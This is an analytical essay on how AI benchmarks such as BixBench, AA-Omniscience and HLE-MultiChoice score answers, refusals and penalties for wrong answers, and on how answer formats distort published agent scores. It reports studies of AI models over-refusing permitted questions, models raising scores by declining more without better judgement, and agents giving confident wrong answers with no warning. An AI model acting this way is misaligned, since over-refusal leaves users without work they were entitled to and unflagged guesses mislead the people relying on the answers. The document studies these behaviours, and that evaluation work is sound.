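The option nevertheless detected wrong answers well. The judge model had rejected all 66 answers that the mapping model declined, and the mapping model declined none of the 100 that the judge had accepted. But the mapping model could do this only because the list of options contained the correct answer. A biologist who receives "32,228" from an agent has no such list, and the agent gave no warning. High precision in this format therefore doesn't mean that a user could trust the answers the agent chooses to give.

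In one of the five cases where the agent itself declined, it had a good reason. Question bix-60-q1 asks for the average treeness "across all 5 trees", but the capsule contains more than five tree files and no rule for choosing among them. Weidener and colleagues call the target underdetermined. In the run they published, the agent answered that the value couldn't be determined, and it scored zero in all three formats. They also report that the agent consistently produced the expected number in repeated runs. Those runs earned credit because the agent settled on the intended files, though it had no rule for choosing them.

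Elsewhere in the paper, Weidener and colleagues are more doubtful about the option. They point out that "insufficient information" is a legitimate scientific conclusion, but that a score on a test with a refusal option may partly measure risk aversion. That explanation doesn't apply to their own agent's score, because the agent could not choose the option and seldom declined in its own words.

### Answering without any data

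In the CoRefine experiment, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (*Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, 2026) gave two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-8B, the 205 BixBench questions without the data files. The models saw four answer options in one version, and in the other they also saw a refusal option, "insufficient information".

The baseline methods sampled 32 answers per question and combined them by voting. Qwen3-32B answered 38.5% of questions correctly (79 questions) with four options and 3.4% (7 questions) when "insufficient information" was added as a fifth. DeepSeek-8B also fell to 3.4% with the fifth option. Of the 6,560 individual answers Qwen3-32B gave with that option available, 89.5% were "insufficient information" and 4.8% were correct.

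These figures give Qwen3-32B a coverage of 10.5% and a precision of about 46%. When it committed to an answer, it was right almost twice as often as a random guesser, but its overall accuracy was a fifth of the guesser's. Accuracy was again slightly lower with voting (3.4%) than with single answers (4.8%).

Jin and colleagues call this severe over-refusal, in which models decline by default instead of reasoning through their uncertainty. That judgement is hard to accept given the questions. One asks for the odds ratio of more severe COVID-19 among vaccinated health workers in a particular regression model. A model can't work out that number without the participants' records, so "insufficient information" correctly describes its situation. The answer key counts this response as wrong because the key is meant for an agent that has the data.

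With four options and no data, a model can score 38.5% on BixBench. That is close to the 40% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached in 2025 after analysing the files, although Sonnet was tested on the larger launch version. Forced answers to declined questions can therefore be right more than 25% of the time, because the options and general knowledge help. A coverage estimate that assumes 25% may then overestimate the share of questions declined.

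Jin and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy with a controller, a small neural network that takes as input the language model's confidence in each word or word fragment of its answer. The controller decides whether to accept the answer, have the model reconsider it or try another approach, or accept its refusal. If the model has to try again, the new prompt removes the refusal option and tells it to commit to an answer. This raised accuracy from 3.4% to 16.3% for Qwen3-32B and 23.4% for DeepSeek-8B. Both scores are still below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four substantive options, and Qwen3-32B had scored 38.5% when it was never given the option to decline.

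The paper presents the controller as able to distinguish excessive caution from genuine uncertainty, using two questions from the study of vaccinated health workers as examples. For the odds ratio, three of the first four attempts declined to answer. The controller ordered another round and then accepted four answers, B, C, D and D, so the correct option, D, won with two votes. For the p-value of a chi-square test, all four attempts declined, and the controller accepted this as genuine uncertainty. But both results must be calculated from the same missing records. If the uncertainty was genuine for the p-value, it was also genuine for the odds ratio, and the correct D looks more like a successful guess than a recovered answer.

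Simple confidence thresholds did no better. Excluding answers outside a chosen confidence range moved Qwen3-32B from 3.4% to 4.4% and DeepSeek-8B from 3.4% to 2.5%. Jin and colleagues explain that Qwen3-32B was more confident when it declined than when it answered correctly. Their figures are 12.17 for refusals and 10.3 for correct answers, but they say lower values mean more confidence, which would make the refusals less confident. In the formula at the start of their paper, higher values mean more confidence, so their explanation holds only if that definition applies to these figures.

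### Whether agents decline without being asked

An agent that writes an open answer can always say that the data don't settle the question. Current agents rarely seem to do this when they are wrong. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an independent run of Anthropic's biology benchmark from November 2026, examined how failed attempts end. In the tasks, the agent gets real datasets with identifying information removed and has to infer that information from the remaining data. In one, it gets RNA samples in labelled groups and must identify which two genes the experimenters suppressed.

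Vals AI ran the full benchmark three times per model, then had the language model GPT-5.6 Terra read the final message of each attempt scored as incorrect and classify the failure. In these attempts, the models overwhelmingly gave confident wrong answers instead of expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's models were more likely than others to remain uncertain or end without a definite answer, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was also prone to confident errors.

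A more accurate model doesn't necessarily fail differently. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both scored 79.3%, with 56 incorrect attempts each, so they look equally reliable by accuracy alone. But a user would prefer the one that more often gives a warning when it fails.

The classification covers only incorrect attempts, so it doesn't show how often an agent hedged but was still right. It also relies on the final message, which may leave out doubts the agent noted earlier. Some of the failures are provider refusals, in which a safety filter blocks a biological task for reasons unrelated to a lack of evidence.

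The BixBench records fit the same pattern: five of the 105 rejected answers were plain statements that an answer couldn't be determined. A mapping model may convert a confident wrong answer from such an agent into "insufficient information". The published score would then present the agent as cautious when users would have found it overconfident.

A model can also become more or less likely to decline while its knowledge stays much the same. In Góral and colleagues' 2024 tests, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected to 99% of arithmetic questions when both options were wrong. After training on human preferences, it objected to 16%, although it still solved 89% when one option was correct. The prompt's wording also mattered. Llama 3.1-405B objected in 42.5% of cases with one prompt and in 80% on average over six similar prompts. The models weren't noticeably more careful with medical questions,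 where a wrong answer could do harm, than with arithmetic.

These models are old, but the results show why refusal rates should be compared between models only when the prompt is the same. Listing "insufficient information" as an option also signals that declining is acceptable, whereas an open question usually implies that an answer exists.

### Questions that can't be answered

BixBench's questions come from finished analyses, so each has a substantive reference answer. Apart from faulty items such as bix-60-q1, no question is meant to be declined. The benchmark can therefore measure how often a system declines, but not whether it would decline when the information is insufficient.

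Other benchmarks include questions that a model should decline to answer, and *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a paper on language puzzles, describes several. SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions to a reading comprehension test, and SelfAware includes questions that are speculative, subjective or without a scientific consensus. Abstain-QA uses multiple-choice questions with no correct option, which test whether a model can detect a bad list of options. That is a different skill from detecting that a dataset lacks the necessary measurements.

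A test with only unanswerable questions has the opposite flaw to BixBench's, because an agent that declines every question gets a perfect score. The table shows results for four hypothetical agents on 100 answerable questions and on the same questions with essential data removed.

| Agent | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Data removed: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
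| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Declines when stuck | 55 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Checks for missing data | 55 | 15 | 30 | 80 |

The last two agents have the same coverage (70%) and precision (79%) on the answerable questions. They differ only on the questions with missing data, where one of them notices that data is missing far more often. But if only those questions are counted, the agent that always declines scores best.

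A simple average over all 200 questions isn't enough either, because the agent that always declines scores 50% and the one that declines when stuck scores 42.5%. Scoring the questions in pairs solves this by giving an agent credit only if it answers the original correctly and declines the copy. Agents that always answer or always decline then score zero. Whichever questions they get right, the agent that declines when stuck gets credit for at most 30 pairs, and the one that checks for missing data gets credit for at least 35.

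Pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions work best if the two versions are alike except for the missing information. *Load-Bearing Context* criticises earlier benchmarks for writing their unanswerable questions separately from the answerable ones, because a model might learn to recognise the style of an unanswerable question without checking the evidence. The paper makes each unanswerable puzzle by deleting one example from a solvable puzzle, so the two differ only in that example.

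*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks, each with an ordinary task that the agent should carry out and a variant where it should stop. On average, agents succeeded on 80.6% of the ordinary tasks and 59.1% of the variants. No agent got more than 60% of the pairs right. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% on ordinary tasks and 43.6% on variants, and every agent except Claude Opus 4.7 favoured acting over abstaining. Lack of skill doesn't explain the failures, because the median agent still failed to abstain on 41% of the variants whose ordinary task it could solve.

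Agents got 67% of the pairs right when they lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when the evidence was conflicting. A missing tool usually produces an error message, whereas an agent has to compare sources to discover that they disagree. Data analysis has many obstacles that produce no error message, such as the mislabelled file of chromosome lengths in BixBench.

*EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in multi-agent systems, reports that on the 2025 benchmark AbstentionBench, even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain. It also warns that artificially altered questions may not resemble the unanswerable requests that users make. Deleting a column is an easy way to make a question unanswerable, but real datasets more often have too few samples or a confounded design, and experts may disagree about whether those still permit a conclusion.

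BixBench's capsules would suit such pairs. For the question about the two bacterial strains, the developers could remove every sample of strain 99 and leave the question unchanged. The agent could still find the genes that differ in strain 97, but not the share of those genes that also differ in strain 99. The developers would have to check that no other file in the capsule contains the missing result and that the agent can't download the original study.

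This test would work without options or a mapping model. The reference answer for the altered question would be that the overlap can't be calculated, and a judge model could compare the agent's open answer with it. The judge could also be instructed to give the point only if the agent names what is missing. An agent would then get the point for writing "there are no samples of strain 99", but not for giving up because its code crashed.

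## Scoring rules that make declining pay or cost

BixBench gives zero points for choosing either a distractor or "insufficient information". Because a guess sometimes earns a point, an agent trained to raise its score has no reason to decline. A refusal option encourages caution only if a wrong answer scores lower than a refusal.

### Three rules

The three rules below all give one point for a right answer and nothing for declining. They differ in how many points they deduct for a wrong answer. Let C be the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones.

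Plain accuracy deducts nothing:

score = C

The classical correction for guessing depends on k, the number of substantive options:

score = C − W / (k − 1)

With four options, an agent loses a third of a point for a wrong choice. The refusal option isn't counted among the four, because picking it isn't a guess.

The third rule starts from a confidence target t, which is the probability of being right above which an answer should pay:

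score = C − W × t / (1 − t)

To see why this deduction works, let q be the probability that an agent's answer is right. The expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

Declining scores zero, so answering is better than declining when this expression is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, and the qt terms cancel, leaving q > t.

The first two rules are special cases of the third. Setting t to 0 gives plain accuracy, and setting it to 1/k gives the correction for guessing. With four options, the correction has a confidence target of 25%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. An agent that can rule out one wrong option guesses right a third of the time, so it still gains by guessing. Open questions have a huge number of possible answers, so the correction shrinks to almost nothing, but the confidence target works as before.

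### The rules applied to 100 questions

Suppose an agent faces 100 questions with four options each. It knows the answers to 40 and can only guess at the other 60. If it guesses on those 60, it gets an average of 15 right and 45 wrong. The last column shows an agent that can rule out two wrong options on each of the 60, so guessing gets it an average of 30 right and 30 wrong.

| Rule | Cost of a wrong answer | Declines all 60 | Guesses blindly | Rules out two options, then guesses |
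|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Correction for guessing | 1/3 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Confidence target, t = 0.75 | 3 | 40 | −80 | −20 |

Under the correction, the blind guesser scores 40 only on average. In more than four runs out of ten, luck would put it ahead of the agent that declined. With the confidence target of 75%, it would have almost no chance of getting ahead, because it would need 45 right answers out of 60 to break even.

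### The case against plain accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring language models by plain accuracy is part of why they keep guessing. They first show that a model will make some false statements after its initial training on text, even if the text contains no errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong. In the second half of the paper, they examine why such errors survive further training, which developers do partly to remove them.

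Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, however uncertain the model is. Declining always scores zero, while any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. They also compare a model that always signals its uncertainty with an otherwise similar one that guesses when unsure. The guesser ranks higher on a benchmark that counts only right answers, although it doesn't warn users when it is guessing.

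They also checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses on a ten-point scale, and it may still rate "I don't know" lower than a fair response with invented details. They think a few special tests for false statements can't offset this as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

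"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target, t, to existing benchmarks. Each question's prompt would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would state how many points are deducted for a mistake. The suggested targets are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the paper's formula, t/(1 − t), gives deductions of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 for the 0.75 target, which would fit a target of two thirds.) Some exams for people have deducted points in a similar way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

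### Objections to the argument and the penalty

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the diagnosis "isn't new", and Kalai and colleagues agree that researchers have studied penalties for years. They add the stated threshold and the demand that mainstream benchmarks adopt it. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* welcomes such a reform but calls it profound, because providers optimise their models for whatever the rankings reward.

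A more serious gap is that the proof shows which response maximises a score, but not how much benchmark scores have shaped any actual model or whether a penalty would make one more careful. A stated penalty helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and one of the paper's own examples gives reason to doubt that it can. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

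Penalties also suit some tasks better than others. Kalai and colleagues want confidence targets in SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Artificial Analysis (2025), announcing its own knowledge test, also objects to grading without a penalty, but makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt that may fail is still useful. The case for a penalty is stronger in BixBench, because running the tests usually exposes a failed patch, while a wrong percentage from a data analysis has no such check.

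The rule also penalizes all mistakes equally. If the reference answer is 35%, an answer of 42.5% loses as many points as 81%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a model can express doubt in other ways, such as hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. They defend the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" as a practical improvement on two.

Penalizing wrong answers also magnifies grading errors on open answers. When a judge model wrongly rejects a correct answer, the agent loses one point under plain accuracy. Under a confidence target, it loses that point and also takes the deduction for a wrong answer, for a total loss of 1 / (1 − t) points, or 4 points at t = 0.75. Weidener and colleagues' judge model rejected eight answers that matched the reference almost exactly. If all eight rejections were mistakes, the agent would lose 32 points on 205 questions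 at t = 0.75. A benchmark with a high confidence target therefore needs a more accurate judge than a benchmark that only counts right answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline

A scoring rule can avoid a fixed target if the model reports how confident it is. Artificial Analysis uses one for what it calls decision models, which pick from a fixed list and return a probability for every option. One of its tests, HLE-MultiChoice, consists of the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Introducing the Artificial Analysis Decision Index v2*, describes how version 1.1 added an option to decline, worded in ten different ways across the test. Each question receives a Decision Score:

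score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 99.5 and a wrong one scores 9.5. At 50% confidence, the scores are 87.5 and 37.5. According to Artificial Analysis, any probability the model puts on "I don't know" lowers p. If the model puts all of it there, p is 0 and the score is 50.

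The formula averages the confidence-target score over every possible t. To make the targets comparable, it multiplies the points at each target by 1 − t, so a right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence p answers at every target below p and declines at the rest. Across all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer gains an average of p − p²/2 and a wrong one loses an average of p²/2. Multiplying this average by 100 and adding 50 gives the Decision Score.

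A model gets the best expected score by reporting its true confidence. If it has a 25% chance of being right, it scores about 53 on average by reporting 25%, but only 32 by reporting 90%. Declining to answer scores 50.

Under this rule, a model can raise its score by declining more questions, even if its accuracy falls. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (December 2026) reports that Snap 1.3, a model from Subquadratic, improved on HLE-MultiChoice by attempting fewer questions. It attempted 22%, down from 50% for the previous version, and its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%.

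These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 41% of all questions to 20%, which explains the higher score. But the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted also fell, from 18% to about 9%. Snap 1.3 declined more often without getting better at picking which questions to decline. The change still helps users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, since the older version was wrong on four of every five questions it attempted.

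Declining can also raise a model's score on a test that wasn't designed to reward it. AA-Symmetry, another part of the same index, checks whether a model gives the same answer when the question is reworded or the options are reordered, so a model that says "I don't know" to every version is perfectly consistent. In November, Artificial Analysis attributed the leading scores on AA-Symmetry to a high rate of declining.

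### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge with open questions, so the model itself decides whether to decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an update that removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The current index uses 3,000 questions.

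The main result of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a net score from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one, and declining changes nothing, so the rule matches a confidence target of 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

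The test also reports a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions that a model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%, so when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%, and earlier in 2026 Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest with 1%.

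Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index weights accuracy at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%, instead of using the net score. A model that always declines therefore gets 5 of the 15 points available from these two measures.

The combination can lower a strong model's total when the model answers more questions correctly. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, and declines the other 10%, has a hallucination rate of 50% and scores 10.5 points. If it then correctly answers a tenth of the questions it used to decline, its accuracy rises to 81%. But its hallucination rate also rises, to 53%, because the wrong answers are now a larger share of the remaining 19%, and its total falls slightly, to 10.47. By contrast, another right answer always raises the net score.

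### Making a model answer what it declined

A penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for making fewer mistakes, but the score doesn't show whether the model declined the right questions. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions, get 55 right and decline the other 30. All the rules above give them equal scores. When both are then required to answer the 30 they declined, the first gets 3 right and the second gets 24. The first had declined questions it mostly couldn't answer, while the second was right on 80% of the questions it had declined, about the same as on those it chose to answer, so its choices were no better than declining at random.

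Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, built a test on this idea. In the first pass, the model may answer or decline. In the second, it gets only the questions it declined, with a prompt that requires an answer. From the two passes, the researchers estimate the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if there is no relation.

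The study tested 16 models on five datasets. It also tested five of the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using four prompts instructing them to be more or less cautious. It compared several measures, including a weighted score that subtracts 0.2 points for every question the model answers, right or wrong. A right answer therefore scores 0.8 points and a wrong one scores −0.2, which is the confidence-target rule with t = 0.2 on a different scale.

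Across the four prompts, the standard deviation of the weighted score was 47% of its mean, compared with 9% for the Refusal Index. Part of this difference arises because a penalised score can easily have a mean close to zero, and dividing by a small mean inflates the percentage. The finding still matters for comparisons because a sentence about caution in the prompt can change a penalised score without changing the model's knowledge.

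Asking the models to be cautious made them right more often on the questions they still answered. It barely changed the Refusal Index, so the models declined more without getting better at choosing what to decline. Accuracy explained less than a quarter of the differences in the index between models. Claude models scored best on the index, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored worse than expected from their accuracy.

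Pan and colleagues also gave five models a text with each question. The average index was 0.48 when the models had to recall facts from training, 0.32 when the text didn't contain the answer and 0.24 when it contradicted itself. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

The Refusal Index ranks models much less consistently than accuracy does, which is a weakness for leaderboards. Across eight test settings, agreement between rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings. Pan and colleagues attribute the stability of the older measures to the effects of accuracy and refusal rates. When they removed both effects, the index had the most stable ranking.

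*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) compared forced answers with optional ones on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA. When 11 models reasoned and then had to choose, they got 86.9% right and 13.1% wrong on average. In the other condition, a model first listed the information it needed, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average rating was at least 0.9. The models answered 87.6% of the questions and got 89.7% of those right, so they were right on 78.6% of all questions and wrong on 8.9%.

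The option to decline thus removed about 4 wrong answers per hundred questions and about 8 right ones. It pays only if a mistake costs about two points or more, which corresponds to a confidence target of roughly two thirds:

| Rule | Must answer | May decline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 86.9 | 78.6 |
| Confidence target, t = 0.5 | 73.8 | 69.7 |
| Confidence target, t = 0.75 | 47.6 | 51.9 |

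Şenol counts about 69% of the refusals as lost value, because declining gave up a right answer. Multiple choice probably makes this loss look larger than it would with open questions, since a model unsure of a fact can still eliminate options or follow clues in them. Şenol reports that a smaller test with 300 open questions from Natural Questions gave results in the same direction as the main test.

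### Stating the rule before the model answers

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to its answer being correct. With a target of 50%, answering earns 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. With a target of 75%, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so it should decline. Unless the model is given the target, it can't determine which is better. If the developers choose the target after the run, they measure how well the model's existing tendency to answer or decline happens to fit their choice.

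Kalai and colleagues consider the wording of the prompt part of the scoring rule. If the threshold is secret, a cautious model scores better at high thresholds and one that answers more freely scores better at low ones, so no imperfect model is best at every threshold. But a single model can be best at all of them if the prompt states the threshold and the model adjusts how often it answers. Developers can check whether a model adjusts by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, since every model gets the same instructions.

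The alternative is to collect a probability with each answer, as the Decision Score does, so that developers can apply any threshold afterwards. An agent on BixBench could write "35%, and I am 60% confident in this result", but developers should still tell it in advance that its confidence will count towards its score.

### When a mapping model did the declining

None of these rules can measure an agent's caution if a mapping model chose the refusal option. Weidener and colleagues' results show how far apart the two can be. With the refusal option, the mapping model recorded 113 right answers, about 26 wrong ones and 66 refusals. At t = 0.75, this gives

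113 − 3 × 26 = 35 points

The agent itself declined in only five of its open answers. Of the others, the judge model accepted 100 and rejected 100, which gives

100 − 3 × 100 = −200 points

Most of the 235-point difference between these totals comes from confident wrong answers that the mapping model turned into refusals. Neither total is a fair score for the agent, because nobody had told it that mistakes would be penalized.

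No scoring rule that works from the chosen option can distinguish a real refusal from a confident answer that fits no option, because the mapping model labels both "insufficient information". In forced choice, the mapping model can instead turn an honest refusal into a wrong number, and the agent would lose three points each time at t = 0.75.

BixBench's two multiple-choice formats resemble a two-pass test, since the mapping model may decline in one and must choose in the other. But they measure how well the mapping model, rather than the agent, picks which questions to decline.

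To measure the agent's own caution, the developers would have to record whether it declined before mapping any answers to options. The prompt would state the penalty and allow the agent to decline. A judge model would then sort the open answers into right, wrong and declined, as Pan and colleagues did. If the developers also want a multiple-choice score, they should give the mapping model only the questions the agent chose to answer, and count an answer that matches no option as wrong.

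## How the choice of format changes published results

Companies that sell research agents often chart their BixBench scores beside their competitors'. Many copy the competitors' scores from other announcements instead of running the agents themselves. A chart may therefore mix scores for open answers and forced choice, single runs and majority votes, and original and revised questions.

### Published scores side by side

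The table covers the full benchmark and Phylo's revised subset, BixBench-Verified-50. Axon is Mirror Physics' agent, and K-Dense Web is a general research agent from K-Dense. In *Speak to a Protein*, Navarro, Torrens-Fontanals and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that answers questions about proteins while controlling a 3D viewer. Their BixBench score dates from 2026. In rows with three scores, the scores follow the order of the formats in the "Scoring" column.

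| System | Date | Questions | Scoring | Mapping model's input | Voting | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 296 | Open; refusal option; forced choice | Notebook and answer | Not stated | 9%; 21%; 33% | FutureHouse |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 296 | Open; refusal option; forced choice | Notebook and answer | Not stated | 17%; 25%; 40% | FutureHouse |
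| Edison Analysis | 2025 | Version not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 46% | Maker |
| Weidener and colleagues' agent | January 2026 | 205 | Open; refusal option; forced choice | Answer only | None reported | 48.8%; 55.1%; 64.4% | Maker |
| Biomni Lab | February 2026 | 205 | Open answer implied | None if open | Not stated | 52.2% | Maker (Phylo) |
| Edison Analysis | February 2026 | 205 | Open answer implied | None if open | Not stated | 42.4% | Phylo |
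| Bioinfoysis | September 2026 | 205 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 82.4% | Maker |
| Biomni Lab | February 2026 | Verified-50 | Open answer implied | None if open | Not stated | 88.7% | Maker (Phylo) |
| Edison Analysis | February 2026 | Verified-50 | Open answer implied | None if open | Not stated | 78.0% | Phylo |
| bio-xyz's agent | February 2026 | Verified-50 | Open; refusal option; forced choice | Not stated | None reported | 71.3%; 85.1%; 90.0% | Maker |
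| K-Dense Web | 2026 | Verified-50 | Open (judge model, string match, range check) | None | None reported | 90.0% | Maker |
| Axon | 2026 | Verified-50 | Forced choice | Not stated | Five runs | 92.0% | Maker |
| Axon | 2026 | Verified-50 | Forced choice | Not stated | None | 89.2% | Maker |
| Speak to a Protein | 2026 | Verified-50 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 78.5% | Maker |

Ten of the 14 rows come from the agent's own maker, and two come from a competitor.

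Half of the rows have no stated scoring method or only an implied one. This supports Mirror Physics' complaint that it is unclear which metric users of BixBench report. Phylo, for example, describes BixBench as a short-answer test, which suggests open-answer grading, but it also lists multiple choice among the benchmark's formats and doesn't specify which produced its scores. Mirror Physics states its own format and number of votes, but not whether its mapping model read the notebook.

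The highest score on the full set, 82.4%, is also hard to compare with other results. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* defines accuracy by "the benchmark evaluation protocol", although BixBench has three. The report's appendix separates questions fit for strict scoring from those that need a range or several accepted answers, but the report doesn't specify whether the 82.4% used this distinction. If it did, Bioinfoysis may have received credit for answers that a stricter judge would have marked wrong if a competitor had given them.

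Sources disagree on the original result, the starting point for measuring progress. Navarro and colleagues put it at about 17% on open answers, which matches FutureHouse's announcement. Phylo puts it at about 21% without naming a model or format. GPT-4o scored about 21% when given a refusal option, so Phylo may have compared its own results with a score from a different format.

Readers can work out some of the missing details from the scores. Each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points, so a single run can't produce Biomni Lab's 88.7%. All four of Phylo's scores on the subset are consistent with an average of three runs, which would mean Biomni Lab answered 133 of 150 correctly. The 78.5% for Speak to a Protein is possible only with at least four runs.

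### Two leaders in different formats

Axon's 92.0% and K-Dense Web's 90.0% differ by one question out of 50. But Axon's score comes from forced choice with voting, and K-Dense Web's comes from open answers. K-Dense published its agent's five misses, so it is possible to estimate what forced choice would have done with them:

- For bix-45-q1, the agent gave a p-value of 1.8E-47, while the reference was 7.7E-54. The nearest of the original four options is the correct one.
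- For bix-43-q2, it gave 5.831, and the string match required 5.81. For bix-27-q5, it gave 56.47, and the accepted range was 55 to 56. Forced choice would probably accept both unless a distractor is nearer.
- For bix-16-q1, it named the gene CCND1, which is itself a distractor, so the answer would stay wrong.
- For bix-61-q5, it gave 2.56 instead of 2.68. According to Mirror Physics, Axon gave the same answer, and forced choice marked it wrong.

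If K-Dense Web kept its 45 correct answers, the first item alone would raise its score to 92.0%, the same as Axon's. Adding the two near misses would raise it to 96.0%, without any voting.

The conversion also works in the other direction. If every accepted answer keeps its point, a forced-choice score F and a recovery rate g imply an open-answer score of

p = (F − g) / (1 − g)

Axon scored 89.2% without voting. That corresponds to about 85% on open answers if its recovery rate was 0.30, as in Weidener and colleagues' study, or about 69% if it was 0.65, as in bio-xyz's run. Axon's actual recovery rate is unknown, but both estimates put it below K-Dense Web.

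### Answer-only scores beside notebook-based scores

In a forced-choice chart, Weidener and colleagues report accuracies of 64% for their agent, 46% for Edison, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33% for GPT-4o. The chart combines scores from their method, which matches an open answer to an option using only the answer, with scores from FutureHouse's method, which uses the agent's notebook and was applied to a different set of questions.

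The lead over Claude looks plausible despite these differences. On open answers, Weidener and colleagues' agent was 31.8 points ahead. If the mapping model recovered 25% of rejected answers for both agents, forced choice would shrink this lead to 23.9 points, close to the actual lead of about 24 points. The notebook could still have had an effect that the change of questions cancelled out.

The lead over Edison is much less certain. Phylo measured Edison Analysis at 42.4% on the full set, apparently with open answers. If 46% were the same agent's forced-choice score on the same questions, adding answer options would have corrected only 6% of its rejected answers, while random guessing would correct 25%. The two figures therefore probably differ in more than the format. Edison may have changed its agent between the tests, or the 46% may not be a forced-choice score.

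If the 46% is an open-answer score, a recovery rate of 25% would raise it to 59.5% under forced choice and cut Weidener and colleagues' lead from 18 points to about 5. If the agent that Phylo tested had the same recovery rate, it would have scored about 57%, leaving a lead of 8 points. Weidener and colleagues' agent is ahead in all these cases, but the size of its lead depends on which answer format Phylo used, which is undocumented.

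### Differences that the format can't explain

Some gaps between published scores are too large for the format alone to explain. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, which collected its competitors' scores from their published evaluations, lists a "GPT-5.2 Agent" at between 69.8% and 73.2% on the full benchmark. In Phylo's test on the same benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.2 scored 38.5%, at least 31 points lower.

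The software around the model could produce such a gap. Bioinfoysis gives its model 78 skills, which are written procedures for tasks such as inspecting files or comparing gene activity. With GPT-5.4, the full system scored 79.0%, and removing all the skills lowered this to 42.4%. Both tests used the same 205 questions and the same evaluator, so the scoring format can't account for the drop of almost 37 points.

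Removing only the 48 bioinformatics skills lowered the score by 19 points. Some of that drop may reflect conventions the team had learned from its audit of BixBench.

*Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* compares three set-ups with the same prompt structure, answer format and grading procedure. GPT-5.4 scored 88.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84.0%, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.0%. Only GPT-5.5 had web access and a second collection of skills, so its lead doesn't come from the model alone. Its only answer marked wrong was CCND1, the same disputed answer that K-Dense Web gave.

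These results also weaken Navarro and colleagues' explanation for Biomni Lab's ten-point lead over Speak to a Protein, which scored 78.5% when they ran it on GPT-5.4. They attributed the lead to tools made for bioinformatics, but their chart compares their own runs with numbers from the public leaderboard. The agents differ in their underlying models as well as their tools, and possibly in how their answers were graded.

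### Changes in ranking

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models with and without answer options on their filtered versions of GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They found that the format changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, so readers can't assume that a ranking from one format holds in the other.

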